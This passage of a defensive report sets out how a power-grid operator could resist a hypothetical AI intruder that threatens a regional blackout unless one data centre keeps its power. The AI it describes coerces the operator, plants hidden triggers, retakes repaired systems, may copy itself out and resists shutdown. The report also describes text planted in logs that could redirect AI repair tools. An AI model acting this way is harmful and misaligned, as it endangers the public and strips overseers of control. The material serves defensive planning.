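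Staff are likely to run short before equipment does. If each substation needs two people at all times for safety, forty substations on twelve-hour shifts need 160 people a day. A large company might manage that for two days by calling in everyone it has. Over a longer period, each post must be filled for 168 hours a week by people who work 40, so it needs 4.2 people, and the total rises to 336. Staffing only the twelve priority substations would take about 100, with travelling crews checking the other 28.

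The official planning periods are much longer than the AI's deadline. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* guidance of 2025 asks operators to be able to isolate vital systems for three months while still delivering critical services. The American version asks for weeks to months. These are targets, and the Australian agency concedes that operators may struggle to meet them at first, partly because of staffing. The length matters in the grid case because the search for the AI's other ways in could take weeks, and an operator that can run by hand for only four days would have to reconnect before the search was finished.

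Crews need fuel for their vehicles, and the control room needs it for generators if it loses power. Several utilities may need fuel, vendors' engineers and incident responders in the same week, so the July 2026 guidance tells operators to check beforehand that their contracts give them priority. It also says nobody should be able to control generators and backup batteries from less important networks.

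### How Ukrainian crews restored power in 2015

On 23 December 2015, intruders took over control-room computers at three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies and opened breakers, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. The attacks began within half an hour of each other. The United States later attributed them to the Russian state, in an update to CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*.

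The intruders had probably been in the companies' networks for more than six months. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by SANS and the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre (E-ISAC), reports that they used that time to learn to operate three different control systems and to prepare faulty software for the devices that pass commands to substations. On the day of the attack, they locked operators out of their own computers and opened the breakers. They then loaded the faulty software, so that the companies couldn't close the breakers remotely even if operators regained control of their computers. They also wiped machines, set at least one company's backup power supply to switch off, and flooded a call centre with thousands of calls.

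The best-documented timings come from one of the companies, Kyivoblenergo. Its notice to customers put the intrusion between 15:30 and 16:30 and said that it had disconnected 30 substations and 80,000 customers. Everyone had power again by 18:56. (SANS and E-ISAC count at least 27 substations across all three companies. That must be too low if Kyivoblenergo's own figure is right, and they suspected as much.)

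Staff restored the supply by driving to the substations, switching them from automatic to manual and closing the breakers by hand. All three companies finished within three to six hours, without working SCADA and while their computers were still infected.

This is good evidence that crews can beat an intruder who has taken over a company's control room. The AI in the grid case could do much the same damage, and the operator could respond the same way. But SANS warned at the time that companies that rely more on automation might not be able to restore large parts of their systems by hand. Recovery could also be harder on a transmission grid than on the local distribution networks that the Ukrainian companies ran. Crews may have to close breakers in a particular order to avoid overloading lines, and a blackout of the whole region would leave them with no live supply to reconnect to. Two months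 after the attack, all three Ukrainian companies were still running under constraints, according to ICS-CERT (2016), the American government's response team for industrial systems.

The Ukrainian crews also arrived after the damage. An operator with 48 hours' notice can have people at the panels when the breakers open, which removes the driving time from those three to six hours.

### One link at a time or all at once

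The Australian guidance aims for complete isolation but favours reaching it gradually, because each disconnection disrupts the business and removing some access early may hinder an attack. A gradual plan suits a threat that builds up over weeks. In the grid case, the intruder is already inside and may be watching, so every stage warns it that another is coming. Stage 1 is the worst in this respect because it breaks the AI's terms while leaving most of its possible routes open.

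Suppose the AI has a 30% chance of noticing any one stage and a 50% chance of attacking if it does. Each stage then carries a 15% risk, and the risk over five stages is

1 − 0.85⁵ ≈ 0.56.

If a blackout costs £100 million, as before, the expected loss is £56 million. Cutting everything in a single step carries the 15% risk only once, so the expected loss is £15 million. But a sudden cut might also cause an outage through some dependency that nobody knew about. A 30% chance of an accidental outage costing £30 million would add £9 million, for a total of £24 million. (The gradual plan could run into the same dependency, but staff would be cutting one link at a time and could quickly reconnect it, so the example ignores that cost.)

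The gradual plan becomes slightly better if the AI isn't paying attention. If it would notice only 4% of stages, the gradual plan has an expected loss of about £10 million, compared with £11 million for the single cut. An operator reacting to a general warning can therefore reasonably disconnect systems in stages. An operator that has received an ultimatum should assume that the AI is watching and disconnect everything at once.

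A sudden cut does less harm if the operator has a rehearsed plan, because tests have already exposed most of the dependencies. An operator without one can still do a lot quietly, such as putting local copies of the login and name services inside the vital network, printing the diagrams and moving crews into position. Some of this will be visible to the AI, which may see changes to the staff rota or new machines on the network. Disguising the work as routine maintenance might help, but the AI may be able to read the maintenance schedule.

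The crews can then act at an agreed time, such as 03:00, without a message that the AI could intercept. Demand is low at that hour, so a mistake would be less likely to overload anything. If there are too few crews for all forty substations, the operator can still cut the control room's command link to every one, usually at a few places. The operator would then be unable to see or control the substations without crews until somebody reached them. That is risky, but it would remove the AI's quickest route to a regional blackout.

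### An intruder inside the isolated zone

CISA tells operators to plan as if attackers already have some access to the OT network. In Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational*, Duncan Greatwood, who runs the security company Xage, concludes that isolation isn't enough for organisations that lack control inside their own systems. His company sells that kind of control, but the point holds for the grid case, where the AI has already opened breakers.

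A relay or an ordinary control-room server probably lacks the computing power to run a large AI model. Isolation would therefore cut the AI off from anything it had left behind, and it could no longer see what was happening or change its plans. But even a simple program left behind can open a breaker. Researchers suspected that a program called Industroyer caused a blackout in December 2016 that affected about a fifth of Kyiv. Once inside a network, Industroyer searches for grid equipment that it can switch off, according to MIT Technology Review's *A Hack Used to Plunge Ukraine Into Darkness*. A later version, from 2022, came with the exact settings of the Ukrainian substation it was meant for. Once in place, the program would not need an outside connection to run the search or use the settings.

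The AI may also have planted an undisclosed trigger that opens the breakers when the link is lost. The 2025 Australian guidance lists malicious actions that "trigger after isolation occurs" among its reasons for being able to rebuild vital systems.

Crews need to be in place before the operator cuts the links, because a hidden trigger could otherwise black out the region while they are on the road. Just before the cut, the crews can switch breakers to local control, which blocks commands from the control room. A compromised relay could still trip the breaker next to it, since relays are built to trip breakers, but disconnecting the relay would leave the line without protection. The crew would disconnect the relay's tripping circuit only if a trusted spare was protecting the same line. Otherwise, they would have to be ready to close the breaker again by hand.

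The operator can limit the damage further by dividing the grid into sections that can run independently. SANS and E-ISAC recommend this for cases where staff can't quickly recover some of the equipment. If a trigger goes off in one section, the others keep their power as long as each can generate enough of its own.

### Checking that isolation holds

Disconnecting every link shown on the network diagram may not fully isolate the system. The NCSC gives the example of an unsecured radio link inside an OT network, which may not appear on any diagram but still gives an attacker a way in. A mobile router that a contractor installed years ago would do the same.

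The July 2026 guidance describes checks that should continue for as long as the isolation lasts. Staff inspect routing tables on both sides of the cut, which list where network equipment should send data. An entry for the office network in a substation's router suggests that a path still exists or that somebody could easily reopen one. Automated tools regularly try to send data across the cut from both sides and raise an alarm if any gets through. Staff also watch the traffic inside the zone for connections that shouldn't be there.

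These checks can fail if the AI controls the equipment that performs them. Many companies divide their networks with software settings, which the guidance calls minimally effective and suitable only as a temporary measure. An intruder with an administrator's password for the network switches could restore the connection and hide the change. Unplugging the cable prevents this because the AI can't plug it back in. If staff have to rely on software settings, they should manage the switches only from dedicated computers on a separate network. The tests should run on machines that have never been part of the suspect systems.

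A clean result doesn't prove that the AI has lost access. A tool that tests only known routes can't detect others, and an AI that still has access may choose not to use it. OpenAI had blocked every weakness it had found in July, but its repairs held for about two days.

Isolation also creates new weaknesses. Vital systems stop receiving security updates, and outside specialists can no longer monitor them. Staff carry files across the gap on USB sticks, which can also carry malicious software, and the computers that scan those sticks may be out of date. In the grid case, this risk applies to every relay log a technician copies and takes to head office. It is safer to use a new stick for each trip and never bring one back into a substation.

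### Communications the intruder can't reach

Crews running substations by hand depend on spoken instructions, so the operator needs a way to talk to them that the AI can't overhear, block or imitate. The company's email, chat and internet phones run on networks that the AI may control. If the AI reads that the crews will act at 03:00, it can open the breakers at 02:50.

The AI could also give false orders. Software can now imitate a voice from a short recording, so the AI might call a crew, pose as the control room and tell them to open the wrong breaker. Crews can protect themselves by calling back on a number from a printed list, repeating each instruction aloud and using code words that staff hand out in person.

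The Ukrainian attackers flooded only a call centre, but SANS and E-ISAC warned that a later attack might cut communications directly and advised utilities to set up a second communications system for essential services. For a grid operator, this could mean its own radios and a few satellite phones, with spare batteries. Mobile phones work only while the nearby masts have power. The radios and satellite phones need testing at each substation, since a thick-walled building or a valley can block the signal.

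NCSC guidance lists getting control of communications among the tasks for the first hours and days after an attack, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance to Aid Incident Response and Recovery*. The NCSC also wants companies to keep their response plans offline and arrange other ways of reaching staff, as Digital Watch's *UK government urges firms to keep paper backups for cyberattack recovery* reports.

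The operator also has to reach people outside the company. *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, advises American utilities to set up backup channels with the federal department responsible for their sector, which for electricity is the Department of Energy. In the grid case, the operator's contact list should also include neighbouring grid companies, the balancing body, hospitals and the AI developers who are searching their records. The operator should give them all the new numbers before the cut, either by hand or over a phone that has never been on the company's network.

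## Removing the intruder and restoring from backups

Crews can keep the power on by hand, but 336 people can't stay at the substations indefinitely. Before they leave, the operator has to remove every way the AI could reach or re-enter the operator's systems (*eviction*) and rebuild those systems from clean copies. This usually takes weeks, so an operator with a 48-hour deadline should isolate first and restore afterwards. CISA likewise defines recovery as restoring compromised systems while they are still isolated, according to TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation*.

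The Australian Signals Directorate considers a complete rebuild especially important when the operator doubts it can evict the intruder or can no longer trust its ordinary backups. Both problems are likely if an AI has spent weeks inside the system. MITRE (2023), an American non-profit that runs research centres for the government, describes a strict version for extreme attacks. Staff start from machines with nothing installed and rebuild only the essential functions, to a basic working level. MITRE excludes switching to a standby system. That makes sense here because a standby that continuously copies the main system would also copy the AI's changes.

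### The order of work

Staff have to save evidence before they clean anything. In May 2021, criminals encrypted most of the computers of Ireland's public health service, the Health Service Executive (HSE). Staff restored or rebuilt some machines before investigators had installed their search tools. PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), a review for the HSE's board, reports that this made it harder to tell which machines the criminals had encrypted. In the grid case, the best evidence is probably on the server that sent the commands to the breakers. Staff can preserve it by copying the server's memory, removing its disks and fitting new ones, which takes only an hour or two.

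Next, staff list every route the AI has or might have into the systems, and close them all at once. If they cancelled one stolen account a day, the AI could use the others to create replacements. Staff then choose a *restore point*, the date of the backup they will rebuild from.

Rebuilding starts with the identity systems. Most companies keep their accounts, passwords and permissions in a central directory, often Microsoft's Active Directory, which other machines check when somebody logs in. If the AI still has an administrator account there, it can take control of each rebuilt server as soon as staff connect it. Staff rebuild the control servers next, along with the laptops that engineers use to program relays. An infected laptop could spread the AI's changes to every relay an engineer plugs it into.

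Field controllers are slow to rebuild because somebody has to visit each one. Staff need to reload its *firmware*, the built-in software that runs the device, and settings such as the current at which a relay trips its breaker. If each of the forty substations has 30 controllers and a technician can reload and test six a day, the 1,200 controllers would take 200 days of work, or ten days for a team of twenty. Some devices may be beyond repair, so the Australian agency advises operators to work out what spare equipment they need and store it where crews can reach it quickly.

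Engineers test each device before connecting it. To test a relay, they inject currents that imitate a fault and check that it trips when it should and not otherwise. A relay with a hidden instruction to trip next Tuesday at 03:00 could pass this test, so the firmware has to come from a copy that staff trust. Checking the version number that the device reports isn't enough, because altered firmware can report a false one.

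Staff then reconnect the systems in stages. The Irish Comptroller and Auditor General's *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022) describes three "gateways" for hospitals where the attackers had been active. Hospitals first restored their internal systems without internet access, then allowed specific internet uses, then returned to normal. The security company Mandiant had to check the hospitals' systems for signs of compromise before they could rejoin the network. The transmission company could likewise reconnect its substations to the rebuilt control room first, then the link to the balancing body, and the office network last.

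### Why the date of first entry matters

A backup copies everything on a machine, including an intruder's programs and accounts. Suppose the AI enters the office network on 10 September with a vendor's password. It reaches the control-room servers on 6 October, changes relay settings on 18 November and opens the breakers on 2 December. The company makes a backup on the first of each month.

| Backup | Office computers | Control-room servers | Relay settings |
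|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Clean | Clean | Clean |
| 1 October | Compromised | Clean | Clean |
| 1 November | Compromised | Compromised | Clean |
| 1 December | Compromised | Compromised | Compromised |

If the investigators have every date right, staff can use the latest clean copy in each column. But the 1 October copy of the control-room servers was made only five days before the AI is thought to have arrived there. If the AI actually arrived on 28 September, restoring that copy would reinstall it. Using the 1 September copy for everything guards against this mistake but undoes three months of legitimate changes.

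Staff can recover some of those changes. They can scan recent measurements and maintenance records, then load them onto clean machines, because such records don't run as programs. Relay settings need more care, since one wrong number can black out a line. Engineers should compare every setting that changed after 1 September with its signed work order.

Real intrusions are harder to date. The infection that led to the HSE attack began on 18 March 2021, and the attackers reached their first HSE server on 7 May and started the encryption on 14 May. Investigators also found infections going back to 24 November 2020. PwC reports no evidence that these contributed to the attack, but a victim who had to choose a restore point before learning this might have gone back to November and lost almost six months of work.

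Companies also need to keep backups for longer than an intruder might go unnoticed. The Comptroller and Auditor General cites an IBM review of 550 organisations, which took an average of 207 days to notice a data breach. A company that deletes its backups after 90 days would have no copy from before such a breach. It would have to reinstall the manufacturers' software and re-enter its own settings from paper.

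### What makes a backup trustworthy

On 27 June 2017 the Danish shipping company Maersk lost most of its computers to NotPetya, destructive software that spread through a Ukrainian accounting program. The Daily Swig's *Serendipity intervened to rescue world’s largest shipping conglomerate in 2017* reports that NotPetya crippled the network within seven minutes and wiped almost every online copy of the company's Active Directory. One copy survived in Lagos because a power cut had taken the office offline. According to Riviera's *Maersk’s chief information security officer shares how the company changed*, Andy Powell, Maersk's head of security, concluded that companies need offline backups and a routine for checking that they work.

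The Lagos copy was useful because NotPetya did its damage all at once, after the server had lost power. If an intruder had spent months adding accounts to the directory, the Lagos copy would have contained those accounts too. A backup therefore has to be kept offline and made before the intrusion began.

An offline copy is also exposed whenever somebody connects it for an update. Some storage protects earlier copies during the update by preventing anyone, including an administrator, from changing or deleting them for a fixed period. Staff can also calculate a short numerical fingerprint of each file when they make the backup, print the fingerprint, and later check that the file still matches it. A match shows that nobody has changed the file since the backup, but not that the file was clean when it was backed up.

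Staff have to test backups by restoring whole systems on spare machines. Maersk had other backups, but the index that listed them was on an infected server, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* (2025). A full test restore would probably have revealed the problem. Internal auditors at Ireland's HSE found in 2019 that its data centres had no standard approach to backup and recovery.

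A grid company needs to back up more than its data. The Australian Signals Directorate asks operators to keep tested, offline copies of the firmware, configuration and processes for all their vital systems. A relay reloaded with only its factory settings may trip under normal load or fail to trip during a fault.

### How long recovery has taken

Attackers had encrypted the data of 1,214 organisations in Sophos' 2026 survey. Of these, 66% used backups to recover, up from 54% the year before. Organisations could give more than one answer, and 48% said they had paid and recovered data. Only 2% got nothing back, so at least 16% must have both paid and used backups, and having a backup evidently didn't always remove the reason to pay.

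The median recovery cost was $375,000 excluding any ransom, but a minority of very expensive cases raised the average to $1.7 million. About 55% of victims recovered fully within a week and 83% within a month. These figures are probably too optimistic for the grid case. They cover all 2,158 organisations surveyed, including the 44% whose data the attackers failed to encrypt or never tried to. None of the organisations had more than 5,000 employees, and the survey did not measure how long it took to rebuild industrial controllers.

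Maersk is better evidence for a large company. Its chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said it had reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days, according to ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack*. CIO Dive reports that he thought the job would normally take at least six months, and that he said business volume fell by only 20% in the meantime. But Adam Banks, who led the technical recovery, said at the 2025 conference covered by Infosecurity Magazine that the business took three months to get fully back online. Both accounts could be true, because a company can reinstall its servers long before everything on them works properly.

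Restoring Active Directory took nine of those first days, even with the Lagos copy, which Banks estimated had saved up to four weeks. Powell thought the target should be 24 hours. Banks had about 10,000 extra people from Deloitte and IBM to help. Microsoft had found a way to break NotPetya's encryption, but staff would have had to apply it to each machine separately. Banks chose to rebuild from scratch instead, which he believed saved another eight to ten days.

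The HSE recovered more slowly, even though it was unusually lucky. It refused to pay the almost $20 million the criminals demanded, but on 20 May they posted a decryption key for free. Mandiant confirmed that the key worked and built a safer tool from it. Staff still had to load the tool onto each device before reconnecting it. About 47% of the servers were usable by 14 June, and all of them were by 21 September, 130 days after the encryption. By then, 1,075 of the HSE's 1,087 applications were working again.

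The Irish case suggests that even a successful ransom payment can leave months of work, because the HSE faced that much work despite having a working key within a week, which is about the best a ransom payer could hope for. The HSE first tried to restore from backups, but many were on disks or tapes, and both official reviews say recovery would probably have taken much longer without the key. Response teams also had no ready list of the most urgent clinical systems, so they couldn't start with those. The HSE did restore its main Active Directory within days, and PwC notes that this was the only part of its IT with a documented recovery plan.

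If manual operation works, operators can restore service to customers before they have removed the intruder and restored their systems from backups. In Ukraine in 2015, manual operation brought power back long before the control centres had recovered.

### Restarting a grid from nothing

If the AI carries out its threat before crews can stop it, the operator may have to restart the whole region's power grid. Most power stations need electricity to run their pumps, fans and control computers before they can generate any. The restart, called a *black start*, therefore begins with the few stations that can start without outside power, such as hydroelectric plants or gas turbines with their own diesel generators. Crews use one of these to send power along a line to a larger station, which can then start its own machinery.

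Generation has to match demand closely throughout, or the frequency drifts too far from its normal 50 hertz and protective equipment disconnects the generators. Staff therefore reconnect customers in small blocks. A common rule of thumb limits each block to about 5% of the capacity then running, or 10 megawatts when 200 are running. Applying the rule takes judgement, because a district that has been without power for hours can draw far more than usual when all its heaters and fridges start together. Before staff join two restarted areas, they have to match the voltage, the frequency and the timing of the alternating current on both sides of the breaker.

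Restoring power is much faster with help from a healthy neighbouring grid. After the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, Spanish operators used hydroelectric stations and power from France and Morocco to re-energise their transmission grid within about 16 hours. They also had working control systems, which a grid company recovering from an AI attack might lack.

FERC and NERC (2017), the American energy regulator and the organisation that sets the country's grid reliability standards, studied which steps of a grid restart become difficult without SCADA, without the energy management system that analyses conditions across the grid, and without the data links between control centres. They also looked for ways to train staff to restart the grid without these systems.

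Crews can use radios and paper diagrams in place of much of a control room, but they can't do by hand what the automatic equipment does to keep a generator stable. The operator should therefore first clean the speed and voltage controls at the black-start stations and the relays along the first line to a larger station. One compromised relay on that line could trip it and force the crews to start again. The devices that check whether two areas match come next, because closing a breaker at the wrong moment can wreck a generator. SCADA and then the energy management system can follow.

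This order may conflict with the plan to send the first crews to the twelve substations that serve critical customers. If six other substations connect the hydroelectric station to the first large power station, the twelve may get no power until crews have cleaned those six. The six also need portable generators or fresh batteries, because the batteries that power a substation's relays and breakers often last less than a day.

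### When the intruder can come back

After the operator removes the AI from its network, copies may still be running elsewhere. Each copy could have the network diagrams, the relay settings and the names of the night-shift staff. The operator can change every password, key and network address, but it can't quickly change the layout of the grid or which lines carry the most power. A returning AI would therefore need less time to plan its next attack.

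Restoring an old backup also restores its weaknesses. A server rebuilt from the 1 September copy still has whatever flaw the AI used on 10 September, so staff have to fix that flaw before reconnecting the server. Infosecurity Magazine's *#GartnerSEC* reports that Maersk designed and strengthened a new version of its Windows set-up in the first three days, before it rebuilt its directory. A utility might not know which flaw the AI used, and the AI may have found another since.

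Repairs can fail simply because they are slower than the intruder. Suppose crews clean four substations a day and the AI retakes *r* of them a day. Clearing all forty takes

40 / (4 − *r*) days.

That is ten days if *r* is zero and forty days if *r* is three. If *r* is four or more, the crews never finish. OpenAI's repairs in July 2026 held for about two days, so an AI might well retake systems this quickly if it can still reach them. Isolation is meant to bring *r* to zero, which is a strong reason to finish repairs before reconnecting anything, even when managers press to get their live data back.

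The operator will probably want to use AI tools for repairs, because they can read logs and compare settings far faster than people. But the intruder may have written some of those logs, and could have planted text in them that an AI tool treats as instructions. The tool may also run on the same model as the intruder. It could then have the same blind spots, or in the worst case share the intruder's aims and leave a way in.

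A model from a different developer, running on a machine with no outside connection, would reduce these risks. It should be able to read files but not change them, and an engineer should approve each repair it suggests. Staff can check its work against the printed fingerprints, which don't depend on any AI. Models from different developers may still share some faults, partly because much of their training text is the same.

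### What tested restoration does to the threat

An operator that can restore its systems quickly loses less in a blackout, and it can build that ability before any AI makes a demand. In the earlier example, a blackout would cost the utility £100 million. Refusing the demand had an expected cost of £50 million, and the utility gained by granting any demand that cost it less than £30 million. Suppose rehearsals cut the expected outage from four days to one, and the cost of a blackout falls in proportion to £25 million. The expected cost of refusing then falls to £12.5 million, and the utility gains only by granting demands that cost it less than £7.5 million.

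The ability to remove the intruder and restore from backups helps even if the AI never learns of it, whereas a declared policy of refusing to give in to threats deters only an AI that believes it. An AI that knows the operator can recover has less to gain from making the threat. The operator could publish the result of a test, such as rebuilding its control room from offline copies in 20 hours, without revealing where it keeps the copies.

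A capable AI might attack the backups before it sends its message, or threaten damage that no backup can repair, such as destroying a large transformer that can take more than a year to replace. Restoring power quickly also helps much less if the AI isn't removed, because it could cause another blackout after each recovery, and four one-day blackouts would cause as much harm as a single four-day one.

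The operator also has to know how long restoration will take. If it refuses because it expects to restart in one day and then needs four, it has accepted an expected loss of £50 million while believing it was £12.5 million. A rehearsal should rebuild the directory, the control room and at least one substation together, using only the staff, spares and copies that would be available during an attack. Testing one server at a time won't reveal that the operator has underestimated the restoration time.

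## Shutting systems down before the threat is carried out

An operator that reaches the last hours of the deadline without having removed the AI or rebuilt any systems can still shut something down before the AI acts. It could stop the service by cutting off some or all of the region's electricity, switch off the control systems behind the service, such as the control-room servers, or try to get somebody to switch off the computers running the AI. A planned power cut would leave customers without electricity and wouldn't stop the AI, whereas shutting down the AI's data centre might stop it without cutting off any households. People in a crisis meeting who say "shut it down" could mean any of these, so the order should name the equipment.

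### Stopping the service

Colonial Pipeline carries nearly half the fuel that the American East Coast uses. Just before 5:00 a.m. on 7 May 2021, an employee found a ransom note on a computer in its office network and told a supervisor in the control centre, who ordered the pipeline to stop. Staff began the shutdown at about 5:55, and by 6:10 they had confirmed that all 5,500 miles had stopped. The company's chief executive gave these times to Congress in *Testimony of Joseph Blount* (Blount, 2021). He said that every employee had the authority to stop work if they believed the safety of the company's systems was at risk, so the supervisor didn't need to ask permission.

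The staff didn't know where the attack had started or how far it had spread, and they feared it would reach the computers controlling the pipeline. Shutting down the pipeline took fifteen minutes, but the company couldn't begin returning all its lines to service until the evening of 12 May, about five and a half days later. In the meantime it moved some fuel by operating the pipeline manually, and employees drove more than 29,000 miles to inspect the pipeline. Panic buying caused fuel to run out in places across 11 states and Washington, according to GBH (2021), a Boston broadcaster.

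The shutdown also made it harder to refuse the criminals. Colonial decided to pay on the first day and handed over about 75 bitcoins, then worth $4.4 million. KTVZ's *Colonial Pipeline CEO defends his handling of ransomware attack* reports that the company paid before it understood how far the criminals had got into its systems. Blount told senators that finding out would have taken days, even with backups. The tool that Colonial received in return helped only "to some degree", he said in testimony reported by the Los Angeles Times (2021). In June the American Department of Justice seized 63.7 of the bitcoins (85%), which by then were worth only about $2.3 million. A grid operator that cuts off its own customers could face similar pressure to concede, because every hour of refusal would then do visible harm.

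Nobody knows whether the malicious software would have reached the pipeline's controls if the company had kept pumping. Blount called the shutdown "absolutely the right decision", but he was defending his own company. The company stopped the fuel because it couldn't be sure that the criminals who had encrypted its office computers wouldn't also reach the controls. With a tested way to isolate the controls, it might have been able to keep the fuel moving.

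How safely a service can stop depends on the physical process.

| Service | What happens when it stops | What restarting takes |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel pipeline | Fuel sits in the pipe, and shortages follow within days | Inspecting the line and starting the pumps in order |
| Water supply | Pressure falls, dirty groundwater can seep into the pipes, and fire hydrants may fail | Flushing the pipes and testing the water |
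| Gas supply to homes | Flames go out, and gas can escape into rooms if the supply returns without warning | Checking appliances home by home |
| Electricity | Lifts and water pumps stop at once, and phone masts follow within hours | Reconnecting customers in blocks |

Some large electricity users are also dangerous or expensive to cut off. A nuclear plant needs power to keep cooling its fuel after the reactor stops, and the metal in an aluminium smelter can solidify within hours of losing power. The operator has to warn these customers or leave them connected.

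Cutting off the whole region would make little sense if the AI could only open breakers, since customers would lose power either way. A partial shutdown can be more useful, because reducing the load from 3,000 megawatts to the 600 that critical customers need leaves the remaining lines with plenty of spare capacity. The AI is then less likely to start a spreading failure by opening one of them. An outage also lets crews work on equipment they can't safely touch while it is in use. A live line needs its protective relays, but once the line is dead, a crew can replace a suspect relay with a clean one that engineers have already set and tested.

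The control room would first agree with the power stations on how fast to reduce their output. It would then disconnect customers block by block to keep generation and demand in balance. It should try to keep several generators running so that it doesn't have to restart the grid from a complete shutdown. Grid operators already have the authority to disconnect customers when that is the only way to prevent a wider collapse, but doing so because of a threat is less clearly their decision. In the United States, the energy secretary can order emergency measures on the grid once the president has declared a grid security emergency in writing.

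### Switching off the control systems

The operator can usually switch off its own control-room servers without asking anybody. The grid keeps running, as it does during isolation, but isolation also leaves the servers running, along with anything the AI has hidden on them. Before the shutdown, crews would take local control of the breakers, and staff would print the current grid diagram and copy the servers' memory, which is lost when the machines lose power. Staff would then switch off the servers and the devices that pass commands to the substations. After that, control-room staff would know only what the crews reported about the grid, and a program hidden in a relay could still open a breaker.

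No published case shows a grid company shutting down systems in response to a threat. The closest evidence comes from British companies that disconnected their business systems during attacks in 2025.

On Friday 25 April, somebody impersonated an employee of the Co-op, a member-owned retailer, and persuaded staff to reset the employee's account. About an hour later the intruder began to misuse it, and the company's defences raised an alert within minutes. Rob Elsey, its head of technology, described what followed in the House of Commons Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). Staff spent up to a day locking accounts, then restricted remote access on the Sunday. The following Thursday, software inside the network tried to contact a website belonging to the attackers, which often happens just before ransomware arrives. The network was contacting about 4,000 websites a minute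 and staff couldn't be sure of catching every malicious one, so they blocked all communication in that part of the network.

The block lasted about a week while staff rebuilt roughly 40 key systems, and services returned after about 14 days. The shops, payments and online business kept working because they ran on separate networks. Depots went back to paper, and the legal services business stopped taking new clients. The attackers had already copied members' names, addresses and dates of birth, which the shutdown could not undo. The Co-op says it never paid the attackers or communicated with them.

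Attackers hit Marks and Spencer, a larger retailer, within days of the Co-op. The Grocer reported that Marks and Spencer expected to lose £300 million in profit and did not expect to restore online clothing sales fully until August. The hackers who claimed both attacks complained to the BBC that the Co-op had shut down its own systems before they could encrypt anything, according to *UK Supermarket Avoided Ransomware Because 'They Yanked Their Own Plug,' Hackers Say* (Jackson, 2025).

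The attackers and the victim agree that the disconnection came before any encryption, and they have little reason to protect each other's reputation. This is fairly good evidence that disconnecting early prevented worse damage at the Co-op, but it doesn't show how much money the company saved. National Technology News' *Cyber attacks on M&S and Co-op classified as Category 2 Systemic Event* reports that daily spending at the Co-op fell by an average of 11% over the first 30 days, but this figure can't be compared directly with Marks and Spencer's lost profit. The two companies also sell different things, and the intruders may have got further into one than the other before anybody noticed. The Co-op's separate networks probably helped as much as its speed, because staff could disconnect one part without closing the shops. Even so, the disruption was serious in the Scottish Highlands and Islands,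 where some places have no other grocer.

The carmaker Jaguar Land Rover shows how expensive a long shutdown can be. Prolific North's *£1.9bn JLR hack “most economically damaging cyber event to hit the UK”* reports that the company switched off systems at all its factories and offices, including sites in China, Slovakia and Brazil, after it realised how extensive an attack was. Production stopped for about five weeks from 1 September 2025. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that rates cyber incidents, put the cost to the country at £1.9 billion and did not expect a full recovery until January 2026, according to *Jaguar Land Rover hack is costliest cyber attack in UK history* (2025). Wells (2025) gives the range as £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion and reports that more than 5,000 organisations were affected.

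The £1.9 billion is the estimated cost of the whole incident, and nobody has published a separate figure for the shutdown. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss*, it includes the costs of responding to the attack and rebuilding computers, as well as suppliers' lost business. Some of those losses would have occurred without the shutdown, and the attackers might have done more damage. Analysts estimated losses of around £50 million a week while production was stopped, according to Retail Systems' *Jaguar Land Rover outage estimated as 'most damaging cyber event'*. Over five weeks that comes to £250 million, about an eighth of the national estimate.

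The gap between those two figures matters for a utility, even though analysts calculated them differently. A company that looks only at its own accounts when deciding on a shutdown may ignore most of the cost, which falls on suppliers and customers. The British government gave Jaguar Land Rover a £1.5 billion loan guarantee, partly to support its suppliers. A carmaker can also build some of the missing cars later, but a utility can't make up for heat that a hospital ward has already gone without.

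### Cutting off the AI's own computers

The AI in the grid case wants one data centre to keep its electricity, which suggests that at least one copy is running there. But the data centre could be a decoy, so investigators should check whether the AI's commands come from there.

If the grid company only cuts the mains supply, backup generators could keep the AI running and connected, with little reason left not to carry out its threat. The data centre's staff can do better by cutting the outside network links first, then stopping the suspect machines and keeping the generators from powering them. If investigators want to study the AI, they may prefer to leave the machines on but disconnected from the network until they have copied the memory.

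Speed matters because an AI model is a set of files that can be copied elsewhere. If the files take up two terabytes and the data centre has a spare connection of ten gigabits a second, the system could send out a full copy in about 27 minutes. The data centre's traffic records may show whether that much data has already gone to an unexpected destination. If it has, the shutdown will remove only one copy of the system and will alert the others.

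Shutting down a computer abruptly may lose some data, but it doesn't carry the physical dangers of shutting down a water or gas network. The harm falls on the data centre's other customers, which might include a bank or the ambulance service. Before the links are cut, somebody has to check who those customers are and, if there is time, move urgent services elsewhere.

Some AI systems cannot be stopped by switching off a single building. Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) notes that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centres. If the intruder is using a model through its developer's ordinary service, the developer can cancel the account within minutes. Withdrawing the model everywhere would be more thorough but would cut off all its other users. Neither step would stop a downloaded copy.

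The owner of the data centre or the developer can agree to a shutdown voluntarily, which would usually be the fastest route. If they refuse, the government needs legal power over them. British ministers can make temporary emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, and these can allow officials to take or destroy property. Shutting down a machine abroad requires another government's help. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises in which RAND rehearsed a US federal response to rogue AI agents.

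Rules written for AI may not bring the government in soon enough. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares several. Europe's code of practice gives developers two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, which is as long as the AI's deadline. New York's law allows 72 hours for safety incidents, and California's allows 24 hours for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These time limits are for reporting an incident to officials, which doesn't by itself shut anything down.

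Shutting down the AI could also set off any trigger it has planted in the substations, so crews should have the breakers under local control before anybody touches the AI's computers.

### When preparations set off the attack

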